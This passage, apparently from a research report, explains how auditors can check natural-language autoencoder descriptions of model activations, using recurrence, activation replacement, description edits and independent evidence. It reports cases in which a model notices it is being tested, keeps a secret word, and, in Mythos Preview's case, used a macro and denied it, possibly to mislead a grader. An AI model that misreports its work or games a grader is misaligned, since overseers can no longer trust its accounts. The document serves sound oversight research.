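**Agreement between neighbouring positions.** Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims which recurred across the last ten tokens of a text were more likely to be true. Suppose a true claim recurs three times as often as a false one. With 24% of details true, the probability that a recurring detail is true would be 49% (the odds rise from 24:76 to 72:76). For themes, the probability would rise from 64% to 84%. Recurrence can therefore make a theme fairly credible while leaving a name or number about as likely to be wrong as right.

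The verbalizer has the same prior at every position, so it can repeat a guess, much as several models can make the same mistake. Checking for recurrence can also miss true claims. Bazzani and Mossing tested models trained to keep a secret word, and the descriptions revealed the word far more often at the start of the model's reply than anywhere else. A flag should include how often a claim recurs, but a single appearance should not be treated as proof of invention.

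An auditor can test whether an explanation depends on the activation by replacing the activation with an average one or one from an unrelated text. If the verbalizer still mentions a grader, for example, that claim probably comes from its learned prior. Software could also compute how much the replacement shifts the log-odds between two specific words, such as "trademark" and "copyright".

In Anthropic's work on test awareness, NLA descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary user conversations. Rewriting test prompts to be more realistic left the rate the same or reduced it. The verbalizer's mentions of tests evidently depended at least partly on the activation.

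But a claim can depend on the activation and still include invented detail. In Li and colleagues' reversed experiment, the activation could convey a person's name, and the verbalizer could then add a favourite food from its own training. Replacing the activation would change the answer, so the test would wrongly indicate that the food came from the activation. To detect this error, researchers need cases like this one, in which the verbalizer has learned something that the target has not.

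An auditor can also edit the description and see whether the target's behaviour changes. For the poem about the carrot, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout one description, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then ended the poem with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. This supports the claim about planning, but adding a mouse-like direction might promote the word "mouse" whatever the model had planned. As a control, the auditor could edit a claim they know is false. If that changes behaviour just as much, the test does not confirm the original claim.

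An auditor can check claims about the text against the text itself and delete any that it contradicts. To check claims about the model, she needs evidence that does not rely on the verbalizer, such as the training data in the Russian case. In another case, Opus 4.6 reported 491, the correct answer to a sum, after a rigged tool had returned 492. The NLA suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers confirmed this with attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output.

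For Mythos Preview, the code shows that the model used a macro and said it had not, so that finding needs no flag. The claim that it did so to mislead a grader rests on the NLA. A flag on that claim should list the tokens where it appears, how often the verbalizer makes similar claims about unrelated activations, and any evidence from another method.
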